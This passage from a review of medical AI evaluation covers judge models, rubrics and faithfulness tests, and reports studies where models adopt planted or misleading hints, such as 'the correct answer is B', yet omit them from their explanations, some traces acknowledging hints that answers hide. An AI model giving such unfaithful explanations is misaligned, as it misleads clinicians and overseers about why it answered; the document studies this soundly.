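Judge models may be too generous without a reference because an omission leaves nothing in the text for them to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes of the kind AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note omitted a fact, and in the other 202 it added or altered one.

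Eight judge designs were tested on how reliably they scored a flawed note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Reliability was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

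Explaining a diagnosis is a different task from recording a consultation, but the same problem probably occurs. A judge model with no reference might well give a high grade to the explanation that mentions only the woman's surgery. If the prompt includes a question about whether the explanation mentions the swollen leg, the judge is unlikely to miss the omission.

### Rare diseases, X-ray reports and intensive care

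*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a model's answers as references because expert references are expensive. The researchers collected 25 questions that patients ask about a group of rare lymphatic disorders and had seven models answer them. Three specialists graded all 175 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5, and agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.85). GPT-4's answers had the highest average grade, 4.77, so they became the references, and the other 150 answers became the test set.

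When given the references, GPT-4 as judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.758 with the specialists' grades, and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.727. Four open models ranged from 0.506 to 0.608. BERTScore had the highest correlation of the similarity scores, at 0.406. Removing the references lowered the correlation for every judge except Qwen3-32B, whose correlation barely changed. The correlation for the weakest judge, DeepSeek-R1-14B, fell from 0.506 to 0.183.

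A correlation of 0.758 is good enough to compare models, but it still allows many errors on single answers. GPT-4 gave high grades to some well-organised answers with important mistakes, for instance about how a disease is inherited. Specialists gave full marks to another answer about inheritance, but in 50 runs with the same prompt, GPT-4o gave it a 5 about half of the time and a 1 about a third of the time.

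The study graded answers to patients' questions. *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics* (Cho and Choi, 2025) came closer to grading reasons for a diagnosis. It scored reports in which competing systems had to explain how chest X-ray findings led to a diagnosis, using two GPT prompts that both took an expert's report as the reference. GPT-White awards up to 100 points under headings such as the accuracy of the observations and the clarity of the causal explanation. GPT-Black adds up to 0.2 at a time for sound causal links and subtracts up to 0.2 at a time for errors and missing diagnoses.

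Cho and Choi conclude that GPT-Black was best at telling good explanations from bad ones, mainly because its scores were the most spread out. This is weak evidence, because random scores would also be spread out. On the reports written from X-ray findings, both GPT prompts gave their lowest score to the experts' joint favourite of the five systems. The experts' scores for the five systems differed by only 0.012, so the experts' ranking also means little. On a second task, in which three systems had to justify a physician's multiple-choice answers, the experts and both prompts agreed on the best system. Cho and Choi acknowledge that they had few reviewers and did not measure agreement between them.

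*Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025) presents xHAIM, a system that explains its predictions about intensive care patients by citing the patients' documents. One prompt told a judge model to find faults in an explanation, and a second told it to use the list of faults as a checklist while grading the explanation from 1 to 5 for its references, its facts and its overall quality. Two people graded 50 explanations for each of two predictions, fluid around the lungs and death within 48 hours. The judge model's averages were close to theirs, so the team had it grade 1,000 explanations.

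The two annotators were co-authors from an operations research centre, not clinicians. The team also compared average grades instead of individual ones. If an annotator gives two explanations a 5 and a 3, and the judge model gives them a 3 and a 5, the averages match but the two disagree on both explanations. Even the averages were not always close. For predictions of death, the judge model averaged 3.36 for factual accuracy, and the annotators averaged 3.64 and 3.70. The larger sample makes the judge model's average more precise, but it is no further evidence that the model can recognise a bad explanation.

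### Rubrics with yes-or-no items

A rubric for the breathless woman's case might look like this, with each item weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A judge model or a person answers yes or no to each item. "Surgery only" is the incomplete explanation that mentions only her operation.

| Criterion | Weight | P | Q | Surgery only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links the recent surgery to a clot | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
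| Links the swollen leg to a clot | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treats the clear X-ray as evidence against pneumonia | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Warns that surgery makes a blood thinner riskier | 5 | No | No | No |
| Uses clear sentences | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score without weights** | | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| **Score with weights** | | 74% | 58% | 32% |

The rubric puts the three explanations in a sensible order and shows where each one lost points. Q still gets more than half marks despite a serious error. A rubric can fix this with a negative item, such as minus 5 for treating the clear X-ray as evidence for pneumonia, which would lower Q's score to 32%. The result depends heavily on who wrote the rubric. Without the item about blood thinners, P would have scored 100%. Model One and Model Two would still score the same.

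The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) summarise its design in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*. HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and was built with the help of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, some with negative points for harmful content, and a judge model marks which ones a response meets. The judge model scored 0.709 for matching physicians' decisions, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5, and it beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes. HealthBench grades whole responses, including how well they communicate, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a response's reasons are good.

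Advocates of yes-or-no items argue that people and models apply them more consistently than a vague five-point scale. Jiang and colleagues cite CheckEval, which replaced such scales with checklists. Average agreement among twelve judge models rose by 0.45, and the scores still correlated well with human judgement. Jiang and colleagues caution that the agreement figures are not corrected for chance. If so, some of the gain could come from having fewer options, because two judges guessing at random agree 20% of the time on a five-point scale and 50% on a yes-or-no question.

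A text can also mention everything on an expert's checklist and get much of it wrong. ExpertLongBench, by Jiang and colleagues, evaluates long texts in nine fields, including medicine, against checklists written by experts. The models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model's F1 score was only 33.4 out of 100, and coverage was weakly related to accuracy.

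Ismail and colleagues used rubrics with weighted items to test GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases. For each case, a practising clinician drafted an ideal answer, which became a rubric of 25 to 62 items that a second clinician reviewed. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial items but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical items. In one case, a combination of a painkiller, a diuretic and a blood pressure drug was causing a patient's kidneys to fail. No model identified this cause or explained that the failing kidneys would clear another drug more slowly.

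Ismail and colleagues call this an "inversion of clinical priority", which overstates the pattern. Only ten items were trivial. The models did about as badly on medium-weight items as on critical ones, and Gemini did slightly worse on the medium-weight items. Mostly, the models followed the required format well but did badly on clinical content. The scores are also low partly because the team kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. One obstetric case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical items that every model missed. In the other four cases, all three models missed 22 of 70 critical items, which is still a worrying number for models released in 2026.

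The obstetric case also shows how strict a yes-or-no item can be. The patient had asthma and dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. Labetalol lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways. One critical item required the answer to call the drug a "relative" contraindication, meaning that doctors should weigh the risk against the benefit. The models treated it as forbidden and scored zero on the item, as would a model that had missed the asthma entirely.

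### Rubrics by clinicians and by models

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether a model could write a separate rubric for every case, since writing them takes time. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics, two for each case, with a median of five weighted items. The rubrics were for scoring notes by Hyperscribe, a product that turns recordings of consultations into updates to the patient's chart.

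Each clinician also chose the best and worst of several notes on the same case. The team accepted a rubric only if a judge model, applying it three times to each note, always scored the best note above the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. This check is useful because it tests whether a rubric captures what its author wanted. However, selecting rubrics this way also accounts for part of the large gap the study reports between the best and worst notes (a median of 83%).

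OpenAI's o3 then wrote one rubric for each case. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the note rankings from two clinicians' rubrics were closer to each other (median Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than those from a clinician's rubric and o3's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the median tau was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and o3's.

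Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing better rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics seem to have stayed the same while the notes changed. More likely, the clinicians' rubrics had little left to distinguish because nearly all the later notes were good, with median scores of about 95%. The o3 rubrics did agree somewhat more with the clinicians' rubrics on how to rank the newer notes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two sets of rubrics would catch the same errors.

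A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and one by o3 cost about two cents. At those prices it makes sense to use both. The company that sells Hyperscribe funded the study and employs several of its authors. The rubrics measured how accurately a note recorded a consultation, not how well it explained a diagnosis. Listing what a patient said may be easier for a model than listing the reasons needed to support a diagnosis.

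Experts also misjudge how much weight rubric items should carry. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each item was. The two were only weakly related on average, and in ten rubrics the less necessary items tended to carry more weight. Leaving out weights avoids this problem, but serious and minor errors then count the same. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 30 unweighted yes-or-no items per case, and its developers acknowledge this limitation.

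### Position, length and familiar text

Judge models can be swayed by things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which they see two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on general chatbot answers and found large differences in position bias, even between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. The most biased model, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

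Qwen 3 8B was also consistent, with a reliability of 0.99 when it repeated the same comparisons. Repeating a test therefore doesn't reveal position bias, but swapping the two answers and asking again does. This bias can't arise when a judge model grades one explanation at a time, as in MedThink-Bench, which is a good reason to prefer that design.

Answer length seems to bias judge models less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice, for any of the 21 models. In the rare-disease study, the correlation between an answer's length and its grade was at most 0.16 for the judge models and 0.17 for the specialists. Neither study ran the more direct test of lengthening an answer while keeping its content the same.

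Judges may also favour text written by themselves or by related models. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemma 3 gave Gemma 2's answers 3.80 on average, while the specialists gave them 2.95. But Gemma 3 scored generously overall, and it overrated a Llama model's answers by almost the same amount. The two best judges in the study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, may have had a similar advantage because GPT-4 wrote the references. Their correlations without any reference were still between 0.66 and 0.70, so a shared style can't explain most of their success. Bolegave and Bhattacharya had GPT-4.1 grade its own explanations and those of other models, but nearly every grade was close to 5, so their results can't show whether it favoured its own.

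### Correlation is not agreement

Most of the evidence for judge models consists of correlations, which don't show whether the grades match. This matters little for ranking models, but it matters when a hospital wants to block every explanation that scores below 3. In the rare-disease study, when Zhao and colleagues grouped the grades into "low accuracy" (1 to 3) and "high accuracy" (4 or 5), GPT-4's correlation with the specialists fell from 0.758 to 0.508.

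Some statistics also make agreement look stronger than it is. Borisov and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, and their best judge model scored 0.66 overall. With only two sets of grades, this coefficient is 0.5 when the grades are unrelated, and 0.66 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.32.

Norman and colleagues also reported the gap of 33 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa. Every judge model had a gap in that range, but only on MT-Bench, a set of general questions where people chose the better of two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on a set of questions with objectively correct answers and 10 points on a third set.

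Chance can't account for the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If people chose evenly among "first", "second" and "tie", 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them, which would lower the kappa further. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but subtracting 33 to 41 points from the agreement figures in a medical study isn't justified.

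The study by Ismail and colleagues shows why. Their three judge models matched the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of the yes-or-no items, but the paper reports no kappa. The clinicians marked about 38% of the items as met. If the judge models did the same, agreement by chance would be about 53%, and kappa would be between 0.85 and 0.89. That is very good agreement, but the clinicians reconsidered some of their decisions after seeing where the judge models disagreed, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the agreement figures come from before or after this.

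A fair defence of judge models is that doctors also disagree with one another. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, a large set of medical tasks on which a panel of judge models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly above the clinicians' 0.43 with each other. Agreeing with doctors as well as they agree among themselves may be the best anyone can expect of a judge model. But both figures are low, and matching doctors at that level doesn't make the grades reliable.

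Judge models have also improved. On the questions with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the medical studies used GPT-4o or an older or smaller model, so their results may understate what a judge can do now. A newer model still needs checking on the task at hand, because good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on the objective questions.

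### The work left for experts

Judge models save experts from reading every explanation, but the best results depended on experts first writing or checking the references or rubrics. In the study by Shah and colleagues, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on this work. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as references, but still needed three specialists to establish that those answers were the best.

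A text by a clinician isn't automatically a good reference. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets against their consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one significant discrepancy, and the two datasets averaged about 11 and 7 per note. Most discrepancies in the larger dataset were missing facts. A judge model that used these notes as references would penalise a model for including facts that the clinician had left out.

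It is also hard to rely on models to decide which errors matter. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models how serious omissions were, the models agreed little (kappa 0.18). Two models given a written severity guide reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different items. An independent clinician who used the guide gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other three. Experts need to write such a guide only once, and then both people and models can use it.

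Experts also have to review cases where judge models and people disagree. Ismail and colleagues returned an item to the clinician whenever at least two of their three judge models disagreed with the clinician's decision. The clinician's second decision was final.

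## Whether the explanation reflects how the answer was reached

Every measure described so far gives Model One and Model Two the same score, because both produce the same explanation, P, for the same record. The difference appears only when someone changes the record and asks both models again.

Researchers often don't check whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning from 2024 and 2025 by what they claimed about it, with extra checks on the medical papers. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the method or the safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model worked.

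A doctor can use a sound textbook explanation to check a diagnosis even if it does not reflect how the model reached the answer. Barez and colleagues accept this, but point out that such explanations can hide systematic errors. If a model usually copies the diagnosis suspected in the referral letter, its explanations will look well reasoned until a letter is wrong. Doctors also give reasons that differ from their real ones, but colleagues can question them and check the documents, whereas readers often accept a model's reasoning without checking it.

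### What "faithful" means

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. They looked at what researchers were testing in practice and identified three assumptions. The first is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Deletion tests usually rely on this independence, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe but don't endorse. Model One violates the independence assumption because the effect of deleting the surgery depends on whether the leg finding is still there.

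Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it always leaves something out, and a critic who looks long enough will find an input where the two differ. They therefore think it is unproductive to keep showing that explanations fail a pass-or-fail test, and would rather know how faithful the explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. By that standard, P is mostly faithful when it comes from Model One and not at all faithful when it comes from Model Two. A hospital might likewise find that a model's explanations are faithful for suspected clots but not for confusion in elderly patients.

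Other authors use "faithful" to mean consistent with a source or with medical knowledge. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, define faithfulness partly as the alignment of a model's reasoning with medical facts, although their formula involves no medical facts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of clinical models, describes a faithful explanation as one whose cited facts "actually support the model's current answer", which could mean that the facts justify the answer medically or that they influenced it.

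The two meanings of "faithfulness" can conflict. P agrees with the record and with medical knowledge whichever model wrote it. If a model misreads the woman's pulse as fast and diagnoses a clot for that reason, the explanation "Her racing pulse fits a clot" is faithful to the model's reasoning but contradicts the record. When a study reports "faithfulness" without defining it, the term could have either meaning.

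### Deleting the evidence

The most direct test is to remove what the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a public question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each of which had to include an exact quotation from the question. The team then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. Removing a step in this study therefore means removing the evidence it quotes, and the model can write new reasoning each time.

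They calculated four figures:

Causal density = average, over all questions, of (deletions that change the answer) / (all deletions)

Damage = average, over questions first answered correctly, of (deletions that make the answer wrong) / (all deletions)

Rescue = average, over questions first answered wrongly, of (deletions that make the answer right) / (all deletions)

Net flip = damage − rescue

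If an explanation has four steps and deleting one of the four quotations changes the answer, that question contributes 0.25 to causal density.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before deletion | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Causal density | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Damage | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rescue | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Net flip | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

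Deleting a step changed the answer only about one time in ten. Because net flips were negative, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign that the explanations are unfaithful. The published net flips differ by a few hundredths from the published damage minus rescue.

That conclusion doesn't hold up, because damage and rescue are rates over very different numbers of questions. The models got only 8 to 14 questions wrong. For ChatGPT-5, a damage rate of 0.05 over 92 questions means losing about five right answers, and a rescue rate of 0.31 over 8 questions means gaining two or three. The same calculation gives about nine lost and two gained for Claude, and eight lost and two gained for Gemini. Deletions therefore did more harm than good, and average accuracy fell for all three models. The confidence intervals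 for Claude's and Gemini's net flips also include zero.

A more serious problem with net flip is that it can penalise faithful explanations of wrong answers. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because it misreads the sentence about the X-ray, and its explanation cites the X-ray. If deleting that sentence leads the model to the right answer, the result counts as a rescue and pushes net flip towards "unfaithful", even though the explanation named what misled the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using correct answers in tests of faithfulness, partly because a test should work equally well on a model's mistakes. Causal density does not use correct answers, and is the most informative of the four figures.

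### Repeating, deleting and rephrasing

Bolla and colleagues combined a deletion test with two tests of stability, on 150 MedQA questions and six models:

- **Explanation Stability Index.** Each model answered each question ten times. A program turned each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs.
- **Causal Faithfulness Score.** The model cited up to five clinical concepts. The team deleted each concept's explicit mentions from the question and asked again. The score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer.
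- **Perturbation Stability Score.** GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question three times without changing its clinical content. The main figure is the share of rewrites that got the original answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation stability | Causal faithfulness | Same answer after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
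| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Only the deletion test examines what drove the answer. Rephrasing can expose an unreliable model, and OpenBioLLM kept its answer on only about half of the rewrites. But a rewrite of the breathless woman's record would still include the referring doctor's suspicion, so Model Two could pass every time. Similarity between explanations from different runs is also weak evidence, because a model can repeat the same false account, or give one of its real reasons on one run and another on the next.

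Deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The score was higher for wrong answers (0.398) than for correct ones (0.212). This was true of all six models, though the gap was not significant for OpenBioLLM. The score was also lower on questions that most of the models answered correctly. MiniMax scored 0.035 on these easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones, though there were only 23 hard questions. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often get the right answer through a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language.

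A worked example from Bolla and colleagues raises doubts about their method. It describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose "low PTH" (a shortage of parathyroid hormone) and cited five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The team counts both as causal, but the printed case mentions neither. The model inferred both, so it is unclear what the team deleted or why the answer changed.

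Random variation could also explain some of the results. OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in only 73% of the repeated runs on average, so two identical runs would disagree at least 27% of the time with nothing deleted. The model's causal faithfulness score is 0.28, barely above that minimum. The paper gives the randomness setting for the repeated runs but not for the deletions. If the deletions used the same setting, we can learn almost nothing about OpenBioLLM from the test. For MedGemma, the minimum is 4% and the score is 0.23, so random variation may matter much less.

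The same problem may affect the comparison between right and wrong answers. Models tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong, and that inconsistency alone would raise the score. Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its causal faithfulness score (a Spearman correlation of −0.466), which is what noise would produce. A simple control would be to ask each question again without deleting anything and subtract the share of answers that change from the score.

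### When deleting a reason changes nothing

Both studies treat an unchanged answer after a deletion as a sign that the model didn't use the deleted evidence, which would be a mistake with Model One. The table shows the two invented models' answers after different deletions from the woman's record.

| What the experimenter deletes | Model One | Model Two |
|---|---|---|
| The surgery | Embolism | Embolism |
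| The swollen leg | Embolism | Embolism |
| The clear X-ray | Embolism | Embolism |
| All three findings that P cites | Another answer | Embolism |
| Everything except those three findings | Embolism | Another answer |

Deleting one finding at a time gives both models a causal density of zero. Only the tests in the bottom two rows distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg call these tests comprehensiveness (how much the model's answer changes when the cited evidence is removed) and sufficiency (how well the cited evidence alone supports the answer).

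Both tests are needed. A third model might answer "embolism" from either the findings or the letter. It would keep its answer if the experimenter deleted all the findings, because the letter would still be there, and it would also keep its answer if the experimenter deleted everything except the findings. P would be an incomplete account of that model, but not a false one.

Real questions contain this kind of redundancy. In an example from Afolabi and colleagues, a baby has silver hair, light skin and repeated infections, and the answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. One deletion removes the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. A model that relied heavily on the infections could still give the same answer.

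Redundancy could also explain why Bolla and colleagues got lower scores on easy questions and correct answers. An easy question usually describes a typical patient, with several clues that point the same way, so deleting one makes little difference. When the evidence is thin or mixed, deleting one clue can change the answer. We would therefore expect low scores on easy questions from a model that reasons well and whose explanations accurately reflect its reasoning.

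We would also expect a model that memorised the question to keep its answer after a deletion. MedQA has been public for years, and a model that recognises a question can answer correctly with half the text missing. Its explanation would then be unfaithful, as Bolla and colleagues suspect. The single-deletion score is the same in both situations, which is why Afolabi and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on causal influence. Jiang and colleagues make the same criticism of it.

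Deleting combinations of evidence would help to show whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Five pieces of evidence have 31 possible combinations, so testing all of them on 100 questions would take 3,100 queries per model, which is feasible. Both teams leave this to future work. Memorisation would need a separate check with new questions.

Asking the model what would change its answer doesn't show how it reached that answer. Model Two could correctly reply that a patient with no surgery and normal legs would be less likely to have a clot, yet ignore both facts in its own answers. *Beyond Accuracy* treats saying what would change an answer as a separate ability.

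### Unnatural text and fixed options

A deletion that does change the answer can also mislead. Few real records contain "REDACTED" mid-sentence, and a model may behave oddly because the text is strange. Barez and colleagues regard this as an open problem for all tests of this kind. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which redaction gave results similar to other ways of masking words, but accept that they can't rule out the problem.

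One alternative is to rewrite the question with a different fact, so that the text stays natural. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite questions this way, estimated how much each concept affected the answer, and compared this with how often the explanations mentioned it. On one MedQA question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32, against 0.10 for the next largest), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and GPT-4o's rarely did.

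However, rewriting changes what the test measures. A record that doesn't mention the leg gives no information about it, whereas "both legs normal" is evidence against a clot. A model might reasonably change its answer in the second case and keep it in the first.

Multiple-choice questions also hide small effects. Suppose the options for the breathless woman are pulmonary embolism, a broken rib, gout, migraine and appendicitis. A model could lose most of the evidence and still choose embolism, because no other option explains breathlessness after surgery, even if its confidence dropped from 95% to 60%. Recording the probability of each option would detect this drop, but the makers of some commercial models don't release those probabilities.

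### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter adds to the question a hint that shouldn't decide the answer, checks whether it does, and then checks whether the explanation mentions it. This avoids the redundancy problem because, if the answer changes, the experimenter knows the hint caused the change, unless it was random variation.

Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified the wrong answers in their explanations without mentioning the pattern.

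Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar trick on models from 2025, giving them three worked examples in which the answer was always B. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but it had little or no influence on the answers.

Adding a blunt hint to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", swayed the models much more. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but was just as likely to follow the hint when it mentioned it as when it didn't.

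Following a user's hint can be reasonable, since the user may know something the model doesn't. The explanations are harder to defend, because a reader would see a medical argument for an answer that the model had mostly taken from the prompt. The explanations may have mentioned the hint more often than counted, because a program searched for phrases such as "using the hint" and would have missed "the question indicates that B is correct".

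The explanations were also only two to four sentences long. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, and reports that models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time when they had more room to write. This is a good reason to test longer explanations, but four sentences are enough to include the most important reason, which in most of these cases was the hint.

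### Different hints, and who they seem to come from

Ji and colleagues tested a wider range of hints in *MedOmni-45°*. They put 1,804 multiple-choice questions to seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. There were seven kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion, a reference to a guideline, a highlighted option and a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer. Each appeared in two versions that pointed to different options. The two main scores were:

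Sycophancy = share of hinted questions on which the model switches to the hinted option

Faithfulness = share of hinted questions on which the model switches to the hinted option and its reasoning mentions the hint

As written, the second formula gives a model that resists every hint a faithfulness score of zero, and its result can't exceed that of the first. Yet Ji and colleagues report faithfulness of up to 84% for QwQ-32B, along with above-average resistance to hints, so they probably divided by the number of switches. Calculated that way, the score is useful. GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, although it had the highest accuracy without hints and resisted them better than the open models. Average faithfulness fell below 10% when the hint was hidden in the structure of the prompt or presented as the model's own earlier answer. The team left o4-mini out of this comparison because it often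 declined to write out its reasoning.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and two open ones, gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They altered 8,627 questions by adding either a made-up clinical fact that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up fact and 49% of the time after the bare statement. The statement raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority, by 53 when it had no particular source, and by 4 when it seemed to come from the patient.

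The referral letter in the invented case works like one of these hints, though nobody planted it. It comes from a doctor, so a model like GPT-5.4 might give it a lot of weight.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also compared reasoning models' long working-out (the reasoning trace) with the response that the user reads. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the misleading addition, depending on the model and the type of addition, compared with 7% to 90% of responses. gpt-oss-120b left out the bare statement in 93% of its responses. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of hints outside medicine, found an even larger gap for the same model, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. The makers of leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so doctors usually get the text that is less likely to mention misleading information.

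A model may also fail to mention a hint because it ignored it. Among responses that didn't mention the bare statement, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong answer, compared with only 2% to 15% of those that didn't mention the false fact. Counting mentions is therefore misleading unless the experimenter also checks whether the answer changed.

### Physicians' and lay people's ratings

Afolabi and colleagues also had physicians and lay people rate the three models' answers to questions from a medical forum, and they describe the physicians' ratings in the abstract as assessments of "explanation faithfulness". The physicians saw only the text, so they couldn't judge faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The prompt asked for concise answers without unnecessary detail, so some answers may have contained little explanation.

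On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave ChatGPT-5 the highest average for medical accuracy (4.03, against 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini) and the lowest for potential harm. The lay people gave the models similar averages for trustworthiness (3.98, 3.91 and 3.83). They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, though the physicians considered them the least complete.

Across the 30 questions, lay people's trust tracked physicians' ratings of medical accuracy only for Gemini, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT-5. These correlations are rough because the averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people.

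The deletion and hint tests used the exam questions instead, so no explanation has both a rating and a test result. The study therefore can't show whether physicians rate more faithful explanations higher. Having the same physicians rate the explanations from the deletion test would have answered that.

### Looking at the reasoning and inside the model

Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had adopted a wrong answer without mentioning the misleading addition to the question. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence, attached each partial trace to the original question without the addition, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer then had to come from the reasoning already written.

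The traces pushed the model toward the wrong answer, and the effect grew as it was given more of each trace. With false facts, the model answered wrongly half of the time once it had about 35% of the trace. With bare statements, it needed about 72%. The traces were therefore not mere decoration, since they influenced the answer even though they left out what had influenced them. The result comes from one small model, and the study had no comparison with unaltered traces.

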